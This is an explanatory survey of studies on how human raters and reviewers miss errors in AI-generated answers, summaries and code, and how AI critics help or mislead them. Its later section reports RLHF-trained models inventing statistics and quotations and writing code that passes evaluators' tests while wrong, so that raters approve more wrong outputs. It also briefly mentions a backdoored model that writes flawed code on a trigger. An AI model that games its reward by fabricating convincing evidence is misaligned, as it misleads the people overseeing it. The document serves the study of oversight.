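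A parent asked about a teenager who had greasy stools after fatty meals, and the answer listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as possible causes. GPT-5 generated a comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually cause this symptom. The doctor reviewing the section at first found no error, but after reading the comment wrote, "I was initially wrong". Crohn's disease does cause greasy stools, and the two diseases often appear together in lists, so the error resembles the one in the question about Moses and the ark.

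Comments can also lead reviewers to see errors that aren't there, but they explain only part of the gap between the first pass and the review. The doctors gave a first verdict before reading the comments and already found errors 65% of the time. This rose to about 85% after they read the comments. The doctors rated more than half of the errors they found at first as serious enough to hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

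Some of the missed errors weren't really the annotators' responsibility. Under their guidelines, they didn't need to verify references, but the doctors could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that the doctors judged wrong had comments about citations. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, with doctors and fact-checkers giving the same verdict about 73% of the time. In one case, a fact-checker found no evidence that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause lasting fatigue, while a doctor accepted it as a possible complication.

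In the first pass, the medical professionals caught 12% of the errors, judging by the doctors' verdicts, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups read different sections, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. Looking things up may have helped more than medical training did. Similarly, people who knew that Noah took the animals on the ark still accepted a question that named Moses instead.

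The whole-answer ratings missed even more errors. When an answer had only one or two sections and the later verdicts found all of them wrong, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". Most of the longer answers with the highest rating had at least one wrong section. Across all the answers, the correlation between the overall rating and the share of wrong sections was only −0.39, where −1 would mean a perfect linear decrease in the rating as that share rose.

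Missed errors also distort later tests that treat the first-pass labels as correct. Where the annotators had all agreed, they had marked only six sections as wrong. Only 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct according to those labels, which makes it look useless as a detector, but 90% were correct according to the doctors' verdicts. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated because GPT-5's own flags helped decide which sections the doctors saw. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again and also tried Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 79% and 84% of the flags were correct.

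MedExpert, another set of medical answers with expert labels, had the same problem. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original experts had not, and found errors in 51. The doctors defined error more broadly than the original experts had, so not all 51 were oversights.

### Raters who caught nearly everything

People can do much better than this. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) built a test called ReaLMistake from 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students annotated the responses after training on practice items. For each response, one person made the annotations and another verified them, which took about six minutes.

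To measure how well people could do the task, the researchers had experts judge 210 of the responses again. Their average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of a rater's flags that are correct, with recall, which is another name for the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 score requires raters to raise few false alarms and catch most of the wrong responses. On GPT-4's responses to one task, for example, the experts raised no false alarms (100% precision) and caught 81.8% of the wrong responses, which gives an F1 of 90.0.

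Most of the responses were wrong, about 62% of GPT-4's and 81% of Llama 2's, which makes the experts' score less impressive. Someone who flagged every response without reading it would average about 83. The experts still did far better than Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators, who scored 33 when checked against the doctors' verdicts. Those annotators would have scored higher by flagging every section.

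The experts caught 88% of GPT-4's wrong responses on average and 99% of Llama 2's. GPT-4 was the stronger model, so its errors may have been subtler. Still, raters in these conditions could find most of the errors in fluent responses from one of the best models of the time.

Kamoi and colleagues designed those conditions carefully. They wanted tasks on which people could give a definite verdict, and they chose three:

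- A model wrote a maths problem and its solution to fit a list of requirements, such as including a particular number.
- A model checked each part of a claim against a passage of evidence.
- A model decided whether a question was answerable or contained a factual mistake.

The first two tasks gave raters all the information they needed. The third required outside facts, but only the kind that Wikipedia covers, and raters had only one short question to check. They still caught 86% of GPT-4's errors. In every task, raters knew exactly what counted as an error. Medical annotators, by contrast, had to check answers that averaged about eight sections, any of which might contain a wrong dose, an outdated recommendation or an invented clinic.

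Extra time probably isn't the main explanation. Scarecrow's workers also had training, and they spent about three and a half minutes on one short paragraph. ReaLMistake's annotators spent less than twice as long on roughly three times as much text, counting both the request and the response, so they had less time per word. The programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers had much less time, so hurry may explain more of their misses. Nobody has varied time, training and the narrowness of the question separately, so how much each one matters is still a guess.

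The gold labels probably raised the experts' score too, because the labels came from people doing the same task under the same instructions. In the medical study, the reviewers had different skills from most of the first-pass annotators, and GPT-5 had flagged possible errors for them.

Kamoi and colleagues also left out tasks that require expert knowledge or very long texts, because annotators would have found them too difficult. Their result therefore shows how well people can rate answers that researchers chose because they could be checked, whereas the medical answers were not chosen that way.

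## Planted flaws in summaries and code, with and without an AI assistant

The doctors who rechecked the medical answers changed some of their verdicts after reading comments, many of them written by GPT-5. An AI assistant might catch many of the errors that raters miss. This kind of help is a form of scalable oversight, which means methods that let people judge output they couldn't judge reliably alone. But an assistant can also be wrong, and it might lead a rater to accept an error they would have caught alone.

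### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this idea at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They gave contractors a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and asked them to write down every flaw they could find in the summary.

Some of the summaries came from a model. The rest came from other contractors, who wrote one honest summary and one misleading one. A misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to recognise. For instance, it could contradict something buried in the text or leave out an important detail that readers would easily overlook. The writers also described the flaws they had planted, usually one per summary, and later checked whether the raters had found them.

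Raters worked either alone or with up to eight criticisms that a model had written and scored for helpfulness, listed from highest score to lowest. They could adopt a criticism with one click and edit it.

| | Without help | With the model's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
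| Model summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Without help, raters missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws, even though they had the original text and no time limit, and their only task was to look for flaws. Saunders and colleagues told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, so some may have missed a flaw because they never reached the passage that exposed it.

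The model's criticisms raised the catch rate by 18 points. Each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true improvement could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The share of invalid criticisms hardly changed, but raters made more criticisms in total, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The writers of the misleading summaries judged whether the criticisms were valid. They knew which flaws they had planted, but they could have been wrong about other supposed flaws.

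The model's own summaries had no list of known flaws, so it is harder to tell how much of the rise from 54% to 78% is real. Most of the extra criticisms were about minor problems or missing information. Reports of false statements also rose, but by less.

Saunders and colleagues also had the model score summaries directly for whether they contained flaws. Choosing the better of two summaries by this score worked better than having people weigh the flaws the model pointed out, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. Raters evidently did not receive everything the models had learned about bad summaries.

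Good writing may have helped to hide the planted flaws, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because it included no badly written versions of the same summaries. The writers deliberately chose flaws that were hard to find, and that alone could explain the low catch rate.

### Inserted bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried a similar approach with programmers. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code and comments on the lines it flags. Contractors ranked its reviews. Most of the training code contained bugs that contractors had inserted, so the rankers knew at least one bug that a good review should mention.

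They then compared reviews by CriticGPT, by ordinary ChatGPT and by contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code, and they could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors, without knowing who or what had written each review, scored it on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks.

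CriticGPT caught the most inserted bugs, followed by ChatGPT, and both caught many more than the contractors did. The contractors who inserted the bugs had tried to pick ones that an AI reviewer sometimes missed, so the choice of bugs should have favoured the human reviewers, if anyone.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they lacked knowledge, particularly of individual Python libraries, and then because the bugs were difficult. Their explanation doesn't involve polish. It comes from their reading of the reviews, not from an experiment, but it shows that people can miss many errors for reasons unrelated to how well the work is presented.

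To test people and the model together, the researchers used a different set of bugs, naturally occurring errors by ChatGPT that an earlier rater had already caught. Each contractor started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. Their reviews included fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. ChatGPT's reviews had the most, but McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as still quite high even for CriticGPT. The contractors in these teams therefore helped mainly by removing false objections, though they kept some that they probably wouldn't have raised themselves.

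Raters preferred CriticGPT's review to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons on these natural bugs, and a team's review to a contractor's in 60%. These figures are weaker evidence than the counts of bugs caught, because raters could take style into account, and the researchers warn that preferences may make a model look better than it is. Polish could therefore cause errors in judging the assistant as well as the work it reviews.

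### Catching more and inventing more

One programmer in the study asked for a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location started with those characters. CriticGPT flagged this as insecure, since files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass the check. But it also flagged the code for opening files only for reading, although the programmer hadn't mentioned writing to them. A rater who took every comment equally seriously would mark the code down for a serious fault and for something that might not be a fault.

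McAleese and colleagues found that the more comments a review contained, the more likely it was to catch a given bug and the more likely it was to include a false or trivial objection. To control this balance, they generated 28 candidate reviews of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + length bonus × number of comments

Suppose one review has two comments and a score of 3.0, and another has five comments and a score of 2.1. With a length bonus of 0.2 per comment, the totals are 3.4 and 3.1, so the short review ranks higher. Raising the bonus to 0.4 changes the totals to 3.8 and 4.1, which puts the long review ahead. In the study, CriticGPT's reviews averaged two to five comments depending on the bonus, and four at the standard setting.

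Changing the bonus makes the critic more or less likely to object, but no better at distinguishing real errors from imagined ones. Better training can improve that, and so can a person who removes bad comments. Reviews by people working with CriticGPT combined completeness and accuracy better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

Nobody knows which setting would produce the best training data. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal experiment would collect ratings and train a separate model for each setting, but that this would cost too much. They assume that ratings improve when raters catch more bugs, but note that a critic could also introduce consistent mistakes.

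The assistants in both studies are now outdated, and current models find far more errors. OpenAI has since written that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI's later code reviewer, based on GPT-5.1-Codex, can search a whole project and run code. It finds more real bugs than a GPT-5 version and raises fewer spurious ones, but developers still have to choose between a reviewer that reports only the most certain problems and one that reports as many as possible. The figures for people working alone are probably less outdated, since people haven't improved in the same way.

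### When a second look helps, and when it doesn't

McAleese and colleagues also tried their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors rerated "flawless" answers without criticism, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

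The difference suggests that ordinary ratings missed errors that people could recognise once the critic pointed them out. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average. Some contractors may also have accepted incorrect criticisms.

In a harder test with objective answers, an early version of the critic had no significant effect on contractors' accuracy. They were given two solutions to a difficult problem like those used in programming contests, one that had passed all the tests and one that had failed. They had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running either. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce even one correct solution to these problems, and in a single review the critic usually couldn't find what was wrong with the failed ones.

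This is a serious limit for scalable oversight because raters most need help on problems near the edge of what a model can do, where an assistant of similar ability is also most likely to fail. If the assistant only fails to flag an error, the rater is no worse off than without it, but an assistant can also mislead the rater by arguing for the wrong answer.

### Questions the assistant gets wrong

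Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, examined those cases separately. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, drawn from eight sets chosen to resemble the work of overseeing AI. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

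Some groups had no assistance, while others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid how confident the model was, hoping to discourage raters from simply following its first choice. In the third condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could accept or change these answers.

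Groups were right 62.5% of the time without assistance, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. The assistance seems to have made little difference.

The results differ greatly depending on whether the model got the question right when it answered alone. Sonnet got about 35% of the questions wrong. On those, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, and groups with Sonnet's suggestions were right 20.6% of the time. On the questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini.

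This table converts the percentages into correct answers per 1,000 questions.

| | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet: number of questions** | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |
| Groups correct without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Groups correct with help | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| **Gemini: number of questions** | 634 | 366 | 1,000 |
| Groups correct without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
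| Groups correct with help | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With Sonnet's help, groups gave 48 more correct answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so the total fell by only 8. With Gemini's help, they gave 72 more where Gemini was right and 52 fewer where it was wrong, so the total rose by 20. In both cases, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but the small change in the total hides this.

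The gains matter little to anyone who already has the model's answer, because a person improves on that answer only by correcting it when it is wrong.

Overall accuracy becomes even more misleading as models improve. Suppose Sonnet got 900 of 1,000 questions right, and its suggestions changed people's accuracy by the same amounts as before. People would answer about 773 questions correctly with the suggestions, up from 723 without them. But they would correctly answer only 21 of the 100 questions Sonnet got wrong, down from 37, and their total would still be far below the 900 that Sonnet got alone.

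### How far to trust the drop in corrections

The 36.7% and 20.6% refer to questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, which are not always the questions on which its advice was wrong. For two of the question sets, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it made suggestions. In one of these, a set of factual questions that call for a search, groups with Sonnet's suggestions were 26.3 points less accurate than unaided groups. Sonnet would probably have given them better advice with web access.

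Shi and colleagues also recruited people for each condition in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned anyone at random, so they treat the differences as observations, not as proven effects of the assistance. It's also unclear how many unaided raters searched the web. Still, the drop appeared with two models and two kinds of help. It also appeared among individual raters when the researchers gave all eight question sets equal weight, with a loss of about 13 points for Sonnet and 11 for Gemini.

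Errors in the answer key could account for part of it. The researchers required the labels in each set to be at least 90% accurate, so up to 10% could be wrong. When a label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer seems to have made a mistake, and people who follow it seem to have trusted it too much. In one case the researchers checked, raters had agreed with the model that an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, contrary to the label. The record of the agent's actions did contain the data theft the model had described.

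The losses matter most where a missed flaw could be dangerous, as in the task where groups judged detailed plans for a household robot. Unaided groups correctly rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for groups with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for those with Gemini's. Aided groups were more accurate on the safe plans, so they may have become more willing to approve plans in general.

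### Why raters followed bad advice

In one example, a user asked an AI system which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The system chose "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. When the user asked for a definitive answer about their gender, the system said it had no information about that. The answer key lists this reply as deceptive because it contradicts the assumption behind the system's first answer.

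All three unaided raters called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument that the reply was truthful because the system had no information about the user's gender. They also included an argument that the earlier answer had implied the user was male. Two of the three raters who saw both arguments chose the wrong one.

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking.

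Sonnet may have written more persuasive arguments for the answers it favoured. If so, the polish that hid errors was in its advice rather than in the work under review. But the same wrong answers to these questions may simply appeal to both people and models. Shi and colleagues didn't vary how well Sonnet argued for each answer, so persuasive writing is only a plausible explanation.

Gemini's help could mislead people even when its own answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini identified the right director, but raters saw only its answers to smaller parts of the question. The three raters who saw these answers each relied on a different one and named a different wrong director. One of the three raters who worked without Gemini's help named the right one.

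On 12.7% of all the questions, the unaided groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect system for choosing between their answer and Sonnet's would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tested many ways of making that choice, mostly based on how confident each side was, but on average these methods did no better than the more accurate side alone.

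AI help may be safer when it gives people something to check rather than an answer. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on an AI system more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. The precise descriptions in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues may have helped for the same reason.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

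Sometimes the AI assistant helping a reviewer also produced the work under review. Coding agents are AI systems that write and change programs with little supervision, and a programmer who is unsure about the result can ask the agent to explain or check its own work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people supervising such an agent on six short Python tasks.

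The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that made an automatic check fail. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that the researchers had planted and the check didn't detect. The code had to pass the check before participants could hand it in, but the instructions said that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

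One task was to add up a gym member's charges and refunds. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example that came with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. But entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would produce a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, and they traced how far each one got.

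| Stage | All attempts (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the automatic test | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from it | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed, including two by other routes | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects, though they usually made some effort to check when they failed. They relied on the automatic test alone in just six attempts. Of the 43 failures, 23 followed general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

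In five more attempts, participants tested for a plausible risk but not the one that mattered. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant; test results help only if the person running the test knows what the right answer should be. In four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

Participants were hardly more confident when they fixed a defect than when they missed it. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't prove that taking more time helps people catch defects, since the 10.8 minutes include the time spent on the repair.

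The success rate also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts. In a class timetable task, the code wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly when the other ended, and participants fixed this error in only 1 of 12 attempts. The overall 39% would therefore have been quite different with another set of defects.

Several participants said afterwards that they had accepted the code because it looked plausible and had passed a check. One said that after the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." But a passing check is evidence, though incomplete, that code works, so trusting it isn't the same as trusting neat presentation. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't compare tidy code with untidy code, so polish is only a possible reason participants missed the flaws.

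### What changed in the second round

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed. They had fixed 28% of silent defects in those tasks, and they fixed 51% in the next three. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 attempts that produced evidence of it in the first three tasks, and in 19 of 20 in the next three.

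After allowing for differences between the tasks, the researchers found clear improvements in recognising and fixing defects. The increases in task-specific checks and in revealing evidence were small enough to be due to chance. The feedback may have taught participants to be more suspicious of code that had passed the check, but they also had more practice with the agent and with this kind of task by then. Every participant got the feedback, so the researchers can't separate these explanations. Participants' average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

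Seeing an obvious failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one task with correct code in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, it would make reliable systems harder to supervise, because someone checking an agent that is nearly always right will usually have just seen it succeed.

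## Training a model on ratings: more convincing wrong answers

A bug that a reviewer misses may harm only that one program. But when developers train a model on people's verdicts, the model learns to produce more of whatever won approval, which may include whatever hid the bug from the reviewer. To test whether such training makes wrong outputs more convincing, Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's outputs from before and after the training.

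After the model was trained on ratings, people approved more of its outputs, including far more of the wrong ones, although the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. Other researchers have since found problems with the training that greatly weaken the result for one of the two tasks.

### True correctness, human judgement and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of how good an output is, which they call rewards:

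- True correctness (R*) is what the developer wants. Careful experts with no time limit can usually establish it, but they cost too much to use throughout training.
- Human judgement (R^human) is the verdict of one person with limited time, who may take shortcuts and miss subtle errors.
- The training reward (R^train) is an automatic substitute for human judgement, usually a reward model.

Training pushes a model towards outputs that earn a high reward, which it can produce by being right more often or by picking up other features that tend to go with approval. Suppose raters don't know when doctors first used insulin but like answers that quote a hospital record. A reward model trained on their choices will give such answers high scores, and a language model trained on those scores can raise its own by inventing a hospital record from 1931, even if nobody intended it to.

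A model can also exploit a training reward in ways that people easily notice. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising program, trained on a simple automatic score, whose summaries people could barely read. The danger is greater when the reward model misses the same errors that people miss, because human approval then rises too and the training seems to have worked.

### Two tasks and three kinds of training

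In the first task, models answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). The researchers kept two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the second task, models wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

Both models had seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which was small even in 2024. The researchers first taught them to imitate human arguments and correct programs. They then trained them further with reinforcement learning, in three set-ups:

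- For passage questions with a task-specific reward, they used a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages.
- For passage questions with a general reward, they used a reward model that had learned from 38,716 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.
- For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

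The two-test rule imitates how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so the rule predicted people's approval better than true correctness did.

The evaluators were more capable than typical crowd workers. The 35 who judged answers to passage questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had dropped ten others after a training phase, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, and they could write tests and run the code. None of the evaluators knew whether an output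 came from the model before or after its training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

The time limits were tight. The programmers had ten minutes. The evaluators had three, although a passage would take about 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Brysbaert estimated. They could look for the relevant part, but they often had to rely on the model's argument.

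### More approval for wrong outputs

| | Passage questions, task-specific reward | Passage questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

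The increases in false acceptance, which the abstract gives as 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape models, reports a drop of 1.8 points with the general reward.

From that figure, we can calculate how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Suppose evaluators judge 1,000 outputs from before training and 1,000 from after it. With the general reward, they approve 94 more outputs after training and make 74 more mistakes, while 18 fewer outputs are correct. This is possible only if about 93 of the 94 extra approvals went to wrong answers. For programs, if correctness stayed exactly the same, all the extra approvals also went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, the same calculation suggests that evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

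After the model was trained, evaluators became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, they would also have approved more of its right answers.

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so each comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question. With about 100 such questions per task, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

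Even before the training, the evaluators were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time on passage questions, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

Carelessness doesn't explain the decline. People used the full three minutes on passage questions both before and after the model was trained on ratings. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. They were also more likely after the training to accept a wrong answer to a passage question with complete confidence.

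### How the wrong outputs changed

Before training, an evaluator could often reject a wrong answer without consulting the passage. In one case, the model argued in detail for answer A but ended by defending B. Its invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. After training, the model more often argued for one answer throughout, and its invented evidence supported that answer.

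One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. The earlier model chose the wrong answer and defended it with general remarks about publishing costs. The trained model chose the same answer but added what looked like quotations from the passage, with estimates in millions and billions of dollars. An evaluator replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

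Real evidence could also mislead evaluators. Both before and after training, the model wrongly argued that the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were aliens rather than robots, and quoted from the story. The evaluator who saw the earlier argument noticed that the quotation didn't support it, but the one who saw the later argument thought it included the evidence needed.

Some of this is polish, since an argument that sticks to one conclusion is better organised than one that changes sides. But Wen and colleagues don't describe any improvement in grammar, and a made-up statistic persuades because it looks like evidence rather than because it is easy to read.

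The programs became less polished after training. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions (separate named pieces that make code easier to follow) and more complicated branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

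The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The program written before training checked the banknotes of the previous two customers, and an evaluator quickly saw that this could fail at the front of the queue. The program written after training was also wrong, but its error was less obvious, and it passed all five tests its evaluator wrote.

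So training can remove the signs people use to detect errors, such as a clumsy argument or a failed test. Fluency is only one of the reasons people miss errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. They modified an earlier method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the request. Their version did little better than chance on the model trained with the two-test reward. A method that catches deliberately planted bad behaviour may therefore miss errors that become harder to see as a side effect of ordinary training.

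### Rewarding true correctness instead

The researchers tested whether the flawed rewards were to blame or whether reinforcement learning makes outputs more convincing whatever the reward. They trained the models again, this time rewarding an answer about a passage only if it was right and a program only if it passed all its tests. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

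Correctness rose on both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On passage questions, the reward depended only on the choice of answer, so the arguments didn't become convincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. On programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, and it also shows that approval can be a poor measure of progress. Only the model trained on correctness improved on passage questions, but approval rose mainly for the models trained on imperfect rewards, so a developer who looked only at approval would have chosen a model that had not improved.

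### Could the models have learned the right answers?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the most important criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented in 2026. They had planned to build on the study and reran some of its code. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, describes two major problems with the passage questions.

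The reward models were given the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could not check the argument against the text, so they could reward it only for sounding right. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in an appendix but don't discuss the missing passage.

During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and in 86% to 89% of cases it judged that the shortened one lacked enough information to answer the question. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained models picked the same letter about 98% of the time. The models had almost no way left to earn more reward except by making their arguments more convincing.

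They then gave both the reward model and the language model the whole passage, which required a newer model that accepts longer texts, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had it reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With the general reward, accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original.

Shortening the passages again, while keeping the new model and instructions, left accuracy close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original, so that small decline must have depended on the older model or its instructions.

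Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether the corrected training would still make wrong answers more convincing. A model with 70% accuracy still makes errors, which could be harder or easier to catch than before. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward, although it was also missing the passage.

In a reply published with the criticism, members of the original team said they had deliberately limited the information. Real raters often can't read a long document for every answer, and the team withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate that. They also pointed out that they never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, and that shortening long inputs is common when computing power is limited.

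The reply is partly right, because many raters do judge answers without access to the truth, and the passage results are a fair warning for them. But the paper presents its method as a standard one, and a developer who noticed that a model was answering questions about text it couldn't see would normally fix the problem. The passage results show what can happen when neither the reward nor the model has access to the relevant facts, but not how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

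The programming result holds up better. The training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A more basic limitation is that the reward came from two easy tests instead of a model of human preferences. Developers who can run code can use many more tests, and the control experiment suggests this would help.

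These effect sizes are also specific to two small, old models, a single level of evaluator skill and short time limits. Current models solve far harder problems, and nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the study with one. They could make fewer errors but ones that are harder to find, so the net effect on raters is difficult to predict.

### Learning ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

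A model can acquire a convincing style even without training on ratings. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained openly available models to copy ChatGPT, using conversations and answers people had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 requests, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

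The researchers also tested factual knowledge with short questions that Wikipedia can answer. The larger model got 20% right before it learned to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT got 31%. Its style had changed a great deal in the meantime:

| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | 20% | 15% | 31% |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
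| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

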